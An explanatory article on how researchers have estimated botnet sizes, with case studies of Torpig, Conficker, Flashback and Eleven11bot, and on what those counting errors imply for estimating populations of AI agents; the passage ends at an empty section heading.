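# Botnet size estimation and what it teaches about counting AI agents

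## What it means to count a botnet or a population of AI agents

A botnet is a network of malware-infected computers, called bots, that a remote operator controls, usually without their owners' knowledge. *Botnets*, a 2011 study by Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder for the European Union's network security agency ENISA, lists the main uses as spam, attacks that flood a website with traffic, and automated theft of banking details. Researchers have tried to measure botnets for about two decades. In *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, Böck, Levin and colleagues found 14 papers that estimate the size of a botnet, the earliest from 2004.

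AI agents now present a similar counting problem. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a mail account. Some agents, called loosely supervised agents here, have an owner but act for long stretches without anyone approving or reviewing what they do. Botnet researchers have already made most of the mistakes that people counting these agents are likely to make, and they documented many of those mistakes well.

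### Bots, command servers and addresses

A bot is useful to its operator only if it can receive orders. In the simplest design, the malware contains the name of a command server that the operator controls, and every bot contacts that server at intervals to report and fetch instructions. The server is thus a rendezvous point, an address that the members of a population contact on their own, and anyone who can watch it can count the callers.

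The observer usually records a caller's IP address, the number that routers use to deliver traffic. Most home customers have no fixed address. Their internet provider lends them one for a limited time, called a lease, through a protocol called DHCP. When the lease ends or the home router restarts, the customer may receive a different address. This reassignment, called address churn, makes one machine look like several. The timing of reassignment varies between autonomous systems, the separately run networks (often one per provider) that make up the internet. In measurements from 2018 that Böck and colleagues use, Deutsche Telekom assigned two thirds of its addresses for 24 hours, while Bell Canada showed no regular period.

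Conversely, ten infected machines can look like one to an outside observer when they share a public address. A home router normally gives the laptops and phones behind it private addresses and uses network address translation (NAT) to rewrite their outgoing traffic so that all of it appears under one public address. Some providers also use carrier-grade NAT, which lets many customers in different households share a single public address.

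### Footprint and live population

Some disagreements about botnet size would remain even if every machine had a permanent, visible serial number. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) asked why another group had reported botnets of up to 350,000 members when their own earlier work suggested that effective sizes rarely passed a few thousand. They concluded that much of the gap came from the counting techniques, and that "botnet size" had no agreed meaning.

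Rajab and colleagues therefore separate two quantities. The footprint is the number of machines that belonged to the botnet at any point in its lifetime, and it describes how far the infection has spread. The live population is the number of bots on the command channel at a given moment, and it describes how much an operator can do with one order at that moment. Few observers see a botnet's whole life, so in practice a footprint has to be given for a stated period.

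Suppose that a piece of malware infects 1,000 new machines every day, and that each stays infected for five days before someone cleans it. On any given day 5,000 machines are infected. Over a 30-day month the footprint consists of the 5,000 machines infected at the start plus 30,000 newcomers, or 35,000 in all. One newspaper could print 5,000 and another 35,000, and both would be right. For a steady live population L, an average stay s and an observation period T, the relation is:

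footprint = L × (1 + T/s)

Over a year, the same botnet reaches a footprint of 370,000, which is 74 times its live population, even though that population has not grown. Rajab and colleagues also found a large gap in a real botnet, which had 48,500 members over the whole tracking period but never more than 3,000 at once.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets, showed how the choice of period affects a count by publishing three counts side by side, as Plohmann and colleagues describe in a companion paper to their study. Each count used a different limit, removing an address after 5, 10 or 30 days without activity, and longer limits gave higher counts.

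The distinction may matter even more for AI agents, because they can be very short-lived. If a company's system starts one agent every minute and each works for ten minutes, ten agents are running at any moment and about 1,450 have run by the end of the day. The company could defensibly say it has either ten agents or 1,450.

### Three quantities between the population and the count

After choosing which kind of size to measure, the observer still has to estimate the number of members from the recorded identifiers. An identifier is any mark the observer uses to tell members apart, such as an IP address or an account name. Three quantities determine how much the number of identifiers differs from the number of members.

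Identifiers per member is the average number of different marks under which one member appears during the observation. Address churn raises it, and so does a longer observation. Members per identifier is the average number of members that share one mark, for instance through NAT. Coverage is the share of the population that the observation point can see at all; a bot whose firewall blocks its calls to the command server is invisible to anyone who watches only that server. Taken as averages, and assuming that the three do not depend on each other, they combine as follows:

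identifiers recorded = members × coverage × identifiers per member ÷ members per identifier

The table applies this to an invented botnet whose true footprint for the month is 100,000 machines.

| Identifiers per member | Members per identifier | Coverage | Addresses recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 25,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 40,000 |
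| 10 | 4 | 40% | 100,000 |

Churn alone inflates the count tenfold, and sharing and poor coverage each shrink it. In the last row all three effects happen to cancel, so the count is correct. The observer cannot know this, because a log with 100,000 addresses would fit equally well with 10,000 machines that used ten addresses each, all of them observed, or with a million machines that shared addresses four to one and of which the observer saw 40%. Plohmann and colleagues also note that because churn and NAT push the count in opposite directions, it is hard to tell even whether a given figure is too high or too low.

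A shorter observation window reduces the number of identifiers per member, but it also reduces the share of the footprint that the observer sees. According to Böck and colleagues, researchers who have only addresses often use windows of 15 to 60 minutes, so that few machines have time to change address. But people switch their machines on and off depending on the time of day. When a botnet spans the globe, it is always night in some of its countries, so a short window never catches all members at once.

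The same three quantities apply to AI agents, but the identifiers are different. One agent may work through several accounts. Hundreds of agents may reach a website from the same cloud provider's address, or use one company's access key. Outside observers never see an agent that works only on a firm's internal systems. It is also less clear what to count as one agent, since it could be a running process, an account or a configured product.

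### Why anyone wants the number

Companies want a count of AI agents first of all for their own inventories. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, tells them to review agents' permissions, retire redundant agents and detect anomalous behaviour, and a company can do none of this for agents it does not know it has. Axios' *The bot population bomb* describes the present spread of agents as a "massive uncontrolled experiment", with security failures among its likely results. To judge how that experiment is going, a regulator needs to know how many agents there are, because a hundred harmful incidents in a month would be alarming among ten thousand loosely supervised agents and much less so among ten million. If a flaw affects every copy of one agent product at once, the live population is more relevant, because it is the maximum number that could misbehave at the same time.

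A count alone would not measure danger. Plohmann and colleagues point out that most flooding attacks of their day involved only hundreds of machines, whatever the size of the botnet behind them. Even so, Giles Hogben, who edited the ENISA study, said in ENISA's *Facing the cyber-zombies* that "the botnet numbers define the political agenda". Press reports at the time credited the Mariposa botnet with over 13 million machines and Bredolab with up to 30 million. Plohmann and colleagues saw a strong incentive to overestimate, since a bigger threat brings publicity and funding, and they advised readers not to put much trust in any figure given without its method and the period it covers.

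### The totals in print

By that standard the published totals for AI agents are weak. The largest are forecasts. Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure*, expect 50 to 100 billion agents in 2026 and 2 to 5 trillion by 2036. Their main model takes the number of internet-connected devices, 25 billion in 2026 and growing by 5% a year, and multiplies it by a number of agents per device:

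agents in year t = (25 billion × 1.05^t) × (2 × 50^(t/10))

The second bracket rises from 2 agents per device to 100 over ten years. The number of devices grows by a factor of only 1.6 in that time, so nearly all of the rise to about 4 trillion agents comes from the assumed multiplier. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues justify the multiplier by "emerging trends" in software design and do not fit it to any series of agent counts. For the starting ratio, they cite a 2023 market report on connected devices, a review article on how firms adopt AI, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. None of the three is about counting agents.

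They also run two models with a ceiling. The logistic version ends near 1.8 trillion in 2036 because its inputs include a capacity of 5 trillion and a growth rate of 0.4 a year. The Gompertz version seems to contain an error, because with the printed constants it starts in 2026 with less than one agent. The population counted also includes chatbots, embedded inference units and "decentralized microservices", small software components that need not involve a language model, so the trillions are not a forecast of loosely supervised agents. In the Axios piece, the investor Rohit Krishnan reaches a similar figure more simply, saying that eight billion people who use agents "in any meaningful sense" would soon have a trillion, or 125 each.

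Surveys give much smaller totals and are at least based on answers from people who run the systems. Gravitee (2026) announced in February that large firms in the United States and Britain had deployed 3 million AI agents, and that 47%, an estimated 1.5 million, ran without active monitoring or security. Gravitee sells agent-management software that addresses this problem. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) reports how the total was calculated from a commissioned poll of 750 technology executives. The mean answer was 36.9 agents per firm. Government estimates put the number of businesses with 250 or more employees at 8,250 in Britain and 77,000 in the United States, and multiplying the combined 85,250 by 36.9 gives 3.15 million.

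If each respondent spoke for a different firm, the polled firms had about 27,700 agents, and the other 99% of the national total is extrapolated from their mean. A few large answers can raise a mean considerably. If ten of the 750 respondents had reported about 1,290 agents each and the other 740 had reported 20, the mean would still be 36.9, but leaving out those ten answers would lower the national total from 3.15 million to 1.7 million. Neither the announcement nor the article gives a median or a margin of error. The announcement puts the share of unmonitored agents at 47%, while the CSO Online article puts it at 53%. These add up to 100%, so someone may have confused the monitored agents with the unmonitored ones.

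In June, Gravitee's press release *More AI agents now work in the US economy* (2026) raised the total to 7.2 million, based on another poll of 750 executives. The release accompanied a product launch and gives neither a mean number of agents per firm nor a new share of unmonitored agents. The British total in the title of Mitchell (2026), *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130*, is exactly 86.44 times 8,250, so Gravitee probably multiplied a mean by the number of large firms again. Mitchell notes that the numbers come from polling, not direct measurement. He also presents the overall figure as an estimate of the global population of AI agents, although the poll covered large firms in two countries.

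Respondents and readers also probably mean different things by "agent". Gravitee describes agents as "digital workers" that carry out complex tasks without human interference. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) asked 360 IT application leaders, also at organisations with at least 250 employees, about tools that need no human oversight. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying any. If that share still held in December, when Gravitee's first poll took place, those firms would have needed an average of around 246 agents each to produce a mean of 36.9 across all firms. Adoption surely rose in between, and Gartner's sample included Asia. Still, the most likely explanation for much of the gap is that executives in the Gravitee poll counted software that works under fairly close supervision.

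Poor coverage, by contrast, makes counts too low. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, found in its own survey that 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they had not known about. Executives cannot report such agents to a pollster, and these agents are probably among the least supervised.

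## Torpig: a sinkhole that could see every infected machine

In January 2009 a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took control of a botnet called Torpig and held it for ten days. Each Torpig bot sent a nearly unique machine identifier with every report to its command server, so the group could count machines and IP addresses in the same traffic. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) reports 182,800 machines and 1,247,642 addresses. Counting addresses would therefore have given almost seven times the number of machines.

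Torpig stole banking logins, card numbers and other passwords. Criminals planted code on legitimate but poorly secured websites, and the code exploited flaws in visitors' browsers to install a program called Mebroot. Mebroot hid in the part of the hard disk that a computer reads before it starts its operating system, and it downloaded Torpig from its own command server. Torpig contacted a separate command server every 20 minutes to deliver whatever it had stolen. The researchers took over only Torpig's server, so the criminals still controlled Mebroot's and eventually used it to end the takeover.

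### How a sinkhole gets its callers

Malware often stores the domain name of its command server instead of an IP address, so that the operator can move the server. The bot looks up the name's current address in the domain name system (DNS) before connecting, so whoever controls the name can choose which server the bots contact. A defender can sometimes persuade the registrar, the company that sells and administers the name, to point it at a sinkhole, and police can seize the server itself. Stone-Gross and colleagues instead bought the names before the criminals did.

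A registrar can easily block a single fixed name, so Torpig used a domain generation algorithm, a routine each bot runs to work out the current names, mainly from the date. Stone-Gross and colleagues print the routine for one of these names, which changed daily. It combines the day, month and year into one number and uses that number to pick three of the name's nine characters. A fourth depends only on the day, two are always "h" and "x", and the last three are a fixed ending for the month. For 25 January 2009 the result is "yhhsx6anj". Every bot with a correct clock generates that name on that day, and anyone else who has the routine can work it out months earlier.

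A bot first tried a name that changed weekly, with the endings .com, .net and .biz in turn. If none of these led to a working command server, it tried the daily name with the same endings, and then three fixed names from its configuration file. It stopped at the first server that gave a valid reply. Kemmerer (2013), a member of the team, explains in the lecture slides *How to Steal a Botnet and What Can Happen When You Do* that bots repeated this sequence every 20 minutes.

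The operators normally registered the weekly .com name, and in a few cases the .net name as a backup, but they did not buy all the names in advance. The researchers computed the names for the coming weeks, found that those for 25 January to 15 February were still available, and registered the .com and .net versions.

This worked because Torpig generated few domain names. Newer variants of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 a day. At the time, a .com or .net name cost $5 to $10 a year, and Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that buying them all would cost $91.3 million to $182.5 million a year. The operator needs to own only one name that the bots will try.

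Torpig's operators also made some domain names harder to predict. *Big up to torpig authors* (Biehn, 2009) quotes the team's project page on a later algorithm that generated names for the sites that spread the infection. This algorithm used an extra byte of input taken from Twitter search trends. A byte has 256 possible values, so a defender buying names weeks ahead would have had to buy up to 256 times as many.

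### Ten days in control

A sinkhole looks like a criminal's command server from the outside, so somebody may well report it. The team rented servers from two hosting companies known for ignoring complaints and bought the domain names from two different registrars. On 31 January, a registrar suspended the .com name after an abuse complaint. The bots switched to the .net name, which the team also owned, and the collection continued.

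The server was ready on 19 January, six days before the bots were due to contact it, but 359 infected machines did so immediately. Based on where these machines were and what they sent, Stone-Gross and colleagues concluded that the machines' clocks were probably wrong.

Once the other bots arrived, the sinkhole had to send them a valid reply, or they would have gone on to the .biz name, which the criminals had already registered. A real command server replied with either a short acknowledgement containing the string "okn" or a new configuration file. The team sent only the acknowledgement, which was easy to forge because other researchers had broken Torpig's weak encryption at the end of 2008.

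On 4 February the criminals used Mebroot to distribute a new version of Torpig with a different domain algorithm, which ended the takeover. Kemmerer lists the biggest open question as why this took them ten days. Several months later the criminals switched Torpig to much stronger encryption. In *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) write that the new encryption made it harder to imitate the command server, and that they could not tell whether their own work had prompted the change.

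### Counting the machines

Every bot had to contact the command server, so Stone-Gross and colleagues describe their view of the botnet as complete. But they saw only the infected machines that were switched on and able to reach their server at some point in the ten days, so they would have missed a computer left off throughout while its owner was on holiday.

Their data suggest that they missed few machines of this kind. More than 75% of all the bots appeared within the first 48 hours, so at most 45,700 appeared later. The researchers also estimated that Torpig infected 49,294 new machines during the ten days, based on a timestamp that is zero when a newly infected machine first reports. If these infections came at a roughly even rate, about 39,000 of them fell in the last eight days and account for most of the late arrivals. Hardly any machines with older infections can then have appeared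 late. If many had been switched off for days at a time, more of them would have.

The identifier, called the nid, is an eight-byte value. Torpig runs the hard disk's model and serial number through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length. If it cannot read these, it uses the serial number that Windows assigns to the disk volume. The nid therefore stays the same when the machine restarts or its IP address changes. It changes if someone replaces the disk, but that also removes the infection.

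In a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, Stone-Gross and colleagues warned that a machine reinfected with Torpig after being clean would get a new nid and might be counted twice. That does not fit their description of the algorithm, since the same disk should produce the same nid. It could be true of machines where Torpig fell back on the volume number to compute the nid, because reformatting a disk changes that number. The later conference version omits the footnote.

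The nid was stable but not quite unique. Stone-Gross and colleagues expected all reports with the same nid to have the same operating system version, language and region setting, Torpig build, and Torpig version. In 2,079 cases they did not, so different machines were apparently using the same nid, and the 180,835 nids in the log were an undercount. The researchers then counted each distinct combination of nid and those four fields as one machine, which gave a total of 182,914.

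This correction could overcount. If an owner upgraded Windows during the ten days, or if Torpig received an update, one machine would have produced two combinations. But even if all 2,079 extra combinations arose this way, the total would be only 1.1% too high. The correction could also undercount, because two machines with the same nid and identical settings still count as one. That error can't be bounded from the data, but it could be large only if many disks had the same model and serial number.

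Virtual machines, which are simulated computers running as software on a real one, often have identical disk details, because two widely used programs for running them, VMware and QEMU, give every virtual machine the same ones by default. Security researchers study malware in virtual machines, so Stone-Gross and colleagues assumed that the 40 hosts whose nids matched these default disks belonged to other researchers. They removed those hosts, along with 74 whose requests no real Torpig bot could have sent, and were left with 182,800. A hardware-based identifier like the nid would work badly for counting AI agents that run in copied virtual machines, because the copies could all share one identifier and be counted as a single agent.

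### Addresses per machine

Dividing 1,247,642 addresses by 182,800 machines gives 6.83 addresses per machine. Stone-Gross and colleagues write that an address count would overestimate the botnet "by an order of magnitude", which rounds 6.83 up to 10, and The Register's *Botnet hijacking reveals 70GB of stolen data* repeated the phrase. Dittrich (2012), in *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet*, writes that other estimates of Torpig's size ran into the millions. Some of these may have been address counts, but Dittrich does not give their methods.

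The factor of 6.83 applies only to a ten-day observation. New addresses arrived at an average of 4,690 an hour and showed no sign of slowing, while new machines became rare after the first two days. Another ten days at the same rate would have raised the total to about 2.4 million addresses. If new infections were the only source of new machines and continued at the same pace, the number of machines would have grown to about 232,000, making the ratio about ten to one.

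It also varied greatly between countries. The last column of this table shows the estimate an analyst would get by dividing each country's addresses by the overall factor of 6.83.

| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine | Addresses ÷ 6.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 | 23,200 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 | 56,100 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 | 47,700 |
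| Poland | 44,117 | 6,365 | 6.93 | 6,500 |
| Britain | 21,465 | 4,792 | 4.48 | 3,100 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 | 600 |

Italy and Germany seem to have the most infections when IP addresses are counted, with the United States third. Counting machines puts the United States first, with more than twice as many infections as Germany. Dividing each country's address count by the overall ratio of addresses to machines corrects the world total but leaves the countries in the same order, with Germany at almost twice its true number and the United States at less than half. An analyst who has only addresses therefore needs a separate correction for each network, which later researchers worked out for other botnets.

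The differences come mainly from how internet providers assign addresses. One machine changed its address 694 times in the ten days. A bot that reports every 20 minutes makes 720 reports in that time, so this machine had a new address almost every time it reported. Another 705 machines each appeared under more than 100 addresses. Together these 706 machines were 0.4% of the botnet, but they produced over 70,000 addresses, or more than 5% of the total.

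Stone-Gross and colleagues saw this rapid churn most often at Deutsche Telekom, followed by the American providers Verizon and BellSouth, and could only speculate about the reason. Deutsche Telekom's 24-hour reassignment, which RIPE Labs also observed, would explain most of Germany's factor of 13.35, because a machine that is on every day gets about ten addresses in ten days. The number of addresses also varied with the type of connection. Machines on dial-up lines averaged 13.05 addresses, those on cable or DSL 7.05, and those in corporate networks 2.37, although the database used for this comparison had no entry for more than half of the machines.

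NAT had the opposite effect. A bot's report contained the machine's own address, and the sinkhole also recorded the public address the report came from. If the machine's own address was in a range reserved for private networks, the machine had to be behind a NAT router or something similar, such as a company's proxy. This was true of 144,236 machines, or 78.9% of the botnet. Among them, the researchers found 9,336 bots that shared only 2,753 public addresses, so counting addresses would have missed more than two thirds of this group.

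These 9,336 bots are only about 5% of the botnet. Most of the other machines behind a router were presumably the only infected computer there, so NAT did not distort their count. In total, NAT hid about 6,600 machines, while churn added more than a million surplus addresses. This balance is specific to Torpig, which mostly infected home computers in many separate households. NAT would have mattered much more if Torpig had infected a whole office, or if a provider had put thousands of customers behind one address.

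### Why an hourly count worked

The address count for the whole period was far too high, but within a single hour the number of bots was on average only 1.3% below the number of addresses. Each online Torpig bot contacted the server three times an hour, so an hour was long enough to catch nearly every active machine and short enough that few of them changed address.

An hourly count would work less well for malware that reports less often. Mebroot contacted its own command server every two hours, so a one-hour count would have missed about half of the machines online. The counting window must be at least as long as the reporting interval and much shorter than the time most machines keep an address. For some botnets, no such window exists. The 1.3% is a net figure, because an hourly count still includes a few machines with several addresses and a few addresses shared by several machines, and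 these errors partly cancel out.

This method let the researchers track the live population over the day. It averaged 48,532, about a quarter of the ten-day footprint. It peaked at 9 a.m. Pacific time, when people in both the United States and Europe had their computers on, and was lowest at 9 p.m. Kemmerer's slides list more than 60,000 active hosts "at any given time", which is well above this average and can only describe the busier hours.

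In their 2011 article, Stone-Gross and colleagues again chart the addresses that contacted the domain names of Torpig's command servers each hour, this time for about ten days in the autumn of 2009. They conclude that roughly 50,000 infected machines were online at the same time, with a peak of 80,000. The botnet had hardly shrunk since the takeover, assuming the bots were still reporting about as often as before.

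Over a full day, the number of addresses was no longer a good estimate of the number of machines. The sinkhole received calls from 179,866 addresses on an average day, and Stone-Gross and colleagues put the difference between addresses and bots at 36.5%. They do not say whether this is a percentage of the addresses or of the bots, so the daily average was either about 114,000 machines or about 132,000.

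"Your Botnet Is My Botnet" notes that the daily average of 179,866 addresses is close to the ten-day footprint of 182,800 machines, and calls it a reasonable approximation. The figures are close only because two unrelated errors happened to be about the same size. A one-day count misses machines that were offline that day, and address churn makes it count some of the online machines more than once. After another ten days, the footprint would have been around 50,000 machines larger and the daily average roughly unchanged, so the two figures would no longer have been close.

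### Running a sinkhole without doing harm

Anyone who runs a working sinkhole can send commands to other people's computers and receives the data the malware steals from them. The team's two principles were to operate the botnet in a way that minimised harm to the victims and the targets of attacks, and to collect enough information to notify those affected and help them recover.

Under the first principle, the sinkhole never sent bots anything except the acknowledgement. An empty configuration file might have stopped Torpig from targeting bank websites, but the researchers feared it could also change the malware's behaviour on a critical machine, such as a hospital server. For similar reasons, they did not send a command to uninstall Torpig. The machines therefore remained infected, and the criminals regained control of most of them.

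Researchers were already debating whether that was the right decision. Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2009), in *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research*, asked whether someone who can take control of a botnet may simply clean up all the infected hosts. Dittrich later arranged the possible responses on a scale from passive observation to complete eradication, and argued that the legal and ethical problems become harder as responses move toward eradication.

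Dittrich describes two later cases in which the authorities went further than the Santa Barbara team. In 2010 the Dutch police used the Bredolab botnet to display a warning on infected computers, with a link to cleaning instructions. In 2011 an American court let the FBI order Coreflood bots to stop running, but required it to get the owners' permission before removing the malware. The Santa Barbara team's restraint seems reasonable, since it was a university group with no court order and even the FBI needed consent to remove a bot.

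Bystanders can also suffer when a botnet's operators fight back. When defenders tried to take over the Mariposa botnet, its operators flooded them with 900 megabits of traffic per second, which disrupted service for hours for uninvolved customers on the same networks. Kemmerer writes that criminal retribution was also a big concern on the first day of the Torpig takeover.

The researchers kept the stolen data because of the second principle. For a count, they needed only the header of each report. The rest included 1,660 card numbers and logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. The researchers encrypted the traffic, removed it from the rented servers and eventually locked it in a safe. Returning the information was hard because banks are reluctant to discuss customers' accounts with strangers who call. According to Kemmerer, the FBI and a cybercrime alliance introduced the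 team to people who could handle the data for a whole country.

The researchers had not sought their university ethics board's approval beforehand because they did not consider the project human-subjects research. They obtained it after realising they were collecting personal information. They also consulted a lawyer, who thought the sinkhole might not count as a wiretap, since the bots had sent the data to that server and nobody had intercepted it in transit.

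## Conficker and Flashback: why published sizes disagreed

The Santa Barbara group could count Torpig well because nearly every bot reached its server and sent a machine identifier. Conficker, a Windows worm that spread from November 2008, sent no identifier. Flashback, which infected Macs in 2012, did send one, but several companies ran sinkholes for it at the same time, and most bots never reached some of those sinkholes. The published totals for each botnet differed by large factors.

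### Conficker: adding up the worm's own counters

The most common variant of Conficker generated 250 possible domain names a day. The Finnish security company F-Secure, which called the worm Downadup, registered some of them and logged the connections they received. On its blog, *News from the Lab* (2009), it reported 2,395,963 infections on 13 January, 3,521,230 the next day and 8,976,038 on 16 January. The last figure came from 353,495 IP addresses, or about 25 infections per address.

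When readers doubted the numbers, F-Secure explained its method. The analysts knew that a whole company's computers could share one IP address. They first tried to tell these machines apart by their User-Agent, the line in a web request that describes the caller's software, but most machines in a standardised corporate network send the same line. Then they noticed that each request also contained a number, "q", which the worm raised by one whenever it broke into another computer through a particular Windows flaw. They added up the highest q for each combination of address and User-Agent.

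Suppose one machine infects three others, and one of those infects two more. Those two machines have counters of 3 and 2, the rest have counters of 0, and the sum, 5, is the number of infections after the first. Each machine infected in this way is counted once by the machine that infected it, so the sum includes machines whose own calls never reached F-Secure. However, the sum counts infections that have happened, while F-Secure wrote that its logs showed more than 8 million infected machines "right now". A computer stays in the total after its owner cleans it, and a computer infected twice is counted twice.

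Sources disagree about how far back the counters go. F-Secure thought that q reset to zero whenever a machine restarted. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran analyzed the worm's code in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* and found that it saves q in the Windows registry and reads it back after a restart. Their account is more specific, since they give the registry key. If they are right, the sum was an attempt to measure the botnet's footprint since the start of the outbreak.

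F-Secure's method also inflated the total when a machine changed its address during the logging period, because it added that machine's whole counter twice. It undercounted machines that shared an address and User-Agent, since it added only the largest of their counters. Infections through USB sticks and network shares did not raise q. F-Secure thought these were at least as common as the infections q counted, so it called its totals "very conservative".

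One reader objected that the worm's creators might have rigged the counter to impress spammers. Nothing in the code suggests they did, but anyone who knew the domain names could have sent requests with an invented q. Somebody had already inflated the count for BlackWorm, which reported each infection to a public web counter. Sophos' *Blackworm Stats* (2006) reports that the counter passed 5 million when only about 300,000 users had the worm. Somebody had used 279 computers to push it up, and analysts could remove those hits only because they had obtained the counter's logs.

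On 23 January F-Secure said its estimate was becoming "more problematic to calculate", because the number of domains it monitored kept changing and reinfections might be inflating the count. That day it published only a count of addresses, which was 1,005,941 for 22 January. This was nearly three times the count from a week earlier, but part of the rise may have come from changes in which domains it monitored.

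By then newspapers had printed figures of 9 and 10 million. Warner (2009), who writes a blog on cybercrime, pointed out that nearly all of the thousands of media reports had F-Secure as their source. Their agreement therefore did not confirm the figures.

Porras and colleagues counted addresses and reported the cumulative total separately from the number active. By late January 2009 they had recorded 4.7 million addresses for Conficker A and 6.7 million for its successor, Conficker B. In early February, fewer than 1 million addresses were active for A and fewer than 3 million for B. A headline based on the same census could therefore have given 11 million or less than 4 million. They judged the press figures "most likely overestimates".

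The Conficker Working Group, a coalition that ran sinkholes for the worm, later published its count as a maximum and said that the true number of infections was between 25% and 75% of it, according to Plohmann and colleagues. When they wrote, that range was 1 to 3 million machines, so the count must have been about 4 million. The widely reported figures were 7 to 9 million.

### Flashback: how one sinkhole hid bots from another

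The Russian antivirus company Dr. Web reported in April 2012 that Flashback had infected more than 600,000 Macs, over 1% of all Macs in use according to eWeek's *Mac Flashback Malware Still Going Strong, Security Experts Say*. Soon after Apple and several antivirus companies released removal tools, Symantec announced that the botnet had shrunk from a peak of 670,000 to 140,000, according to The Register's *Dr. Web disputes Flashback Mac Trojan bot army estimates* (2012). Kaspersky Lab's count was even lower, reported as 30,000 in Computerwoche's *Flashback botnet not shrinking, huge numbers of Macs still infected* and 45,000 in Tom's Hardware. Dr. Web replied that about 650,000 Macs still had the malware.

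The counts differed because of the order in which the bots tried their command servers. Dr. Web explained in iClarified's *Dr. Web Says Flashback Trojan Infections Have Not Been Significantly Reduced* (2012) that it had registered the main domain names at the beginning of April, and that bots contacted those first. They then tried other names, one of which led to a third party's sinkhole that used a tarpit, which accepts a connection and keeps it open without completing the exchange. A bot stuck there never tried the remaining names, including the ones Symantec had registered for its count. Liam O Murchu of Symantec gave this explanation to SC Magazine, and the company conceded that the number of infected Macs had barely changed since the outbreak.

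The table shows what each company's figure represented. Dr. Web could tell machines apart because each bot sent its Mac's UUID, an identifier that stays the same when the IP address changes.

| Company | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Web | 817,879 | Bots that had connected at any time |
| Dr. Web | 717,004 | IP addresses on 16 April |
| Dr. Web | 595,816 | Mac UUIDs on 16 April |
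| Dr. Web | 550,000 | Infected machines in 24 hours, on average |
| Symantec | 140,000–142,000 | Macs that reached its sinkhole |
| Kaspersky | 30,000–45,000 | Macs that reached its sinkhole |

Dr. Web's own figures are compatible with each other. The largest is a footprint. On 16 April, Dr. Web counted 20% more addresses than UUIDs, a surplus consistent with address churn within a day. The headline figure of 650,000 has no stated period and falls between the daily counts and the footprint.

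Symantec's and Kaspersky's sinkholes each missed most of the active machines. Measured against the 595,816 UUIDs, Symantec's recorded about 24% of the machines active in a day and Kaspersky's between 5% and 8%. Nobody seems to have explained why Kaspersky's share was so much smaller. Perhaps its domain names came later in the sequence the bots tried.

Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* mentions counts for a single day that ranged from more than half a million to 1 million, but does not name the company that gave the highest figure. Address churn on the scale that Dr. Web observed would explain a count of only about 700,000.

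### Bots that no sinkhole records

Jose Nazario, a researcher at the network security company Arbor Networks, described more common obstacles than tarpits in a talk that Threatpost summarised in 2012. Many networks use blocklists of harmful domain names, which their DNS servers refuse to look up. A botnet's domain names often stay on these lists after a defender has taken them over, so bots in those networks remain infected but never reach the sinkhole. Some internet providers redirect bots to their own sinkholes, which also keeps them out of everyone else's count. Machines that are switched off go uncounted too, as they did with Torpig.

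Nazario used Blaster, a Windows worm from 2003, to show how much two methods can disagree. Arbor estimated 800,000 infections, and Microsoft later reported 8 million. Arbor had monitored a large block of unused addresses, where any connection attempt probably came from a worm looking for victims. Microsoft's figure came from software that ran on the infected computers. NAT can make many infected PCs appear as one address, and a firewall that blocks the worm's outgoing connections hides them completely from Arbor's monitoring. Microsoft's software could detect each of these PCs, although it might count one again if it was reinfected after a clean-up. These differences suggest that Arbor's figure was too low, but they don't show that 8 million was right, and Nazario was still trying to identify what caused such gaps.

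### Eleven11bot: healthy cameras in the count

A dispute in 2025 had a different cause. Nokia's Deepfield unit, which analyses network traffic, found a botnet of security cameras and video recorders that was flooding telecom and gaming companies with traffic, and named it Eleven11bot. SecurityWeek reports that Nokia estimated its size at roughly 30,000 devices on 28 February and that the Shadowserver Foundation's scans found about 86,400 a few days later. On 5 March GreyNoise (2025), a company whose sensors record attempts to probe or break into computers, wrote that the true number was probably below 5,000. The sizes published within that week differed by a factor of at least 17.

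According to GreyNoise, the count of over 86,000 seems to have relied on a string that researchers took for a sign of infection. The string is part of a remote-management protocol in devices built on HiSilicon chips and sold under many brand names, so an uninfected camera returns the same string as an infected one. This error counts devices that never belonged to the botnet, so it is separate from errors caused by churn, NAT or coverage. Identifying AI agents by traces of a common software library would risk the same mistake if ordinary programs also used that library.

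The locations support GreyNoise's explanation. Shadowserver's list had 25,000 devices in the United States and 10,000 in Britain. GreyNoise checked 1,400 suspicious addresses supplied by Censys, a company that scans the internet, and found that it had seen 1,042 of them active in the previous 30 days. Of these, 61% were in Iran. The two lists apparently covered mostly different devices.

GreyNoise's own estimate is also open to doubt. It rests partly on the number of devices in use that run a particular vulnerable recorder software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company conceded the total could be higher. The number of vulnerable recorders limits the botnet's size only if the botnet spreads through that flaw alone, but GreyNoise had also reported that it guesses weak passwords and attacks another brand of camera.

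Nokia stood by its estimate of 30,000, which it said came directly from attack data combined with its own scans. Attack data can reveal bots that never touch GreyNoise's sensors. But a count based on attack data can include the same device more than once if its address changes during a days-long attack, though GreyNoise thought such changes unlikely for these devices. The figure of 86,400 is probably wrong, but it remains unclear whether 5,000 or 30,000 is the better estimate.

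### Incentives and errors

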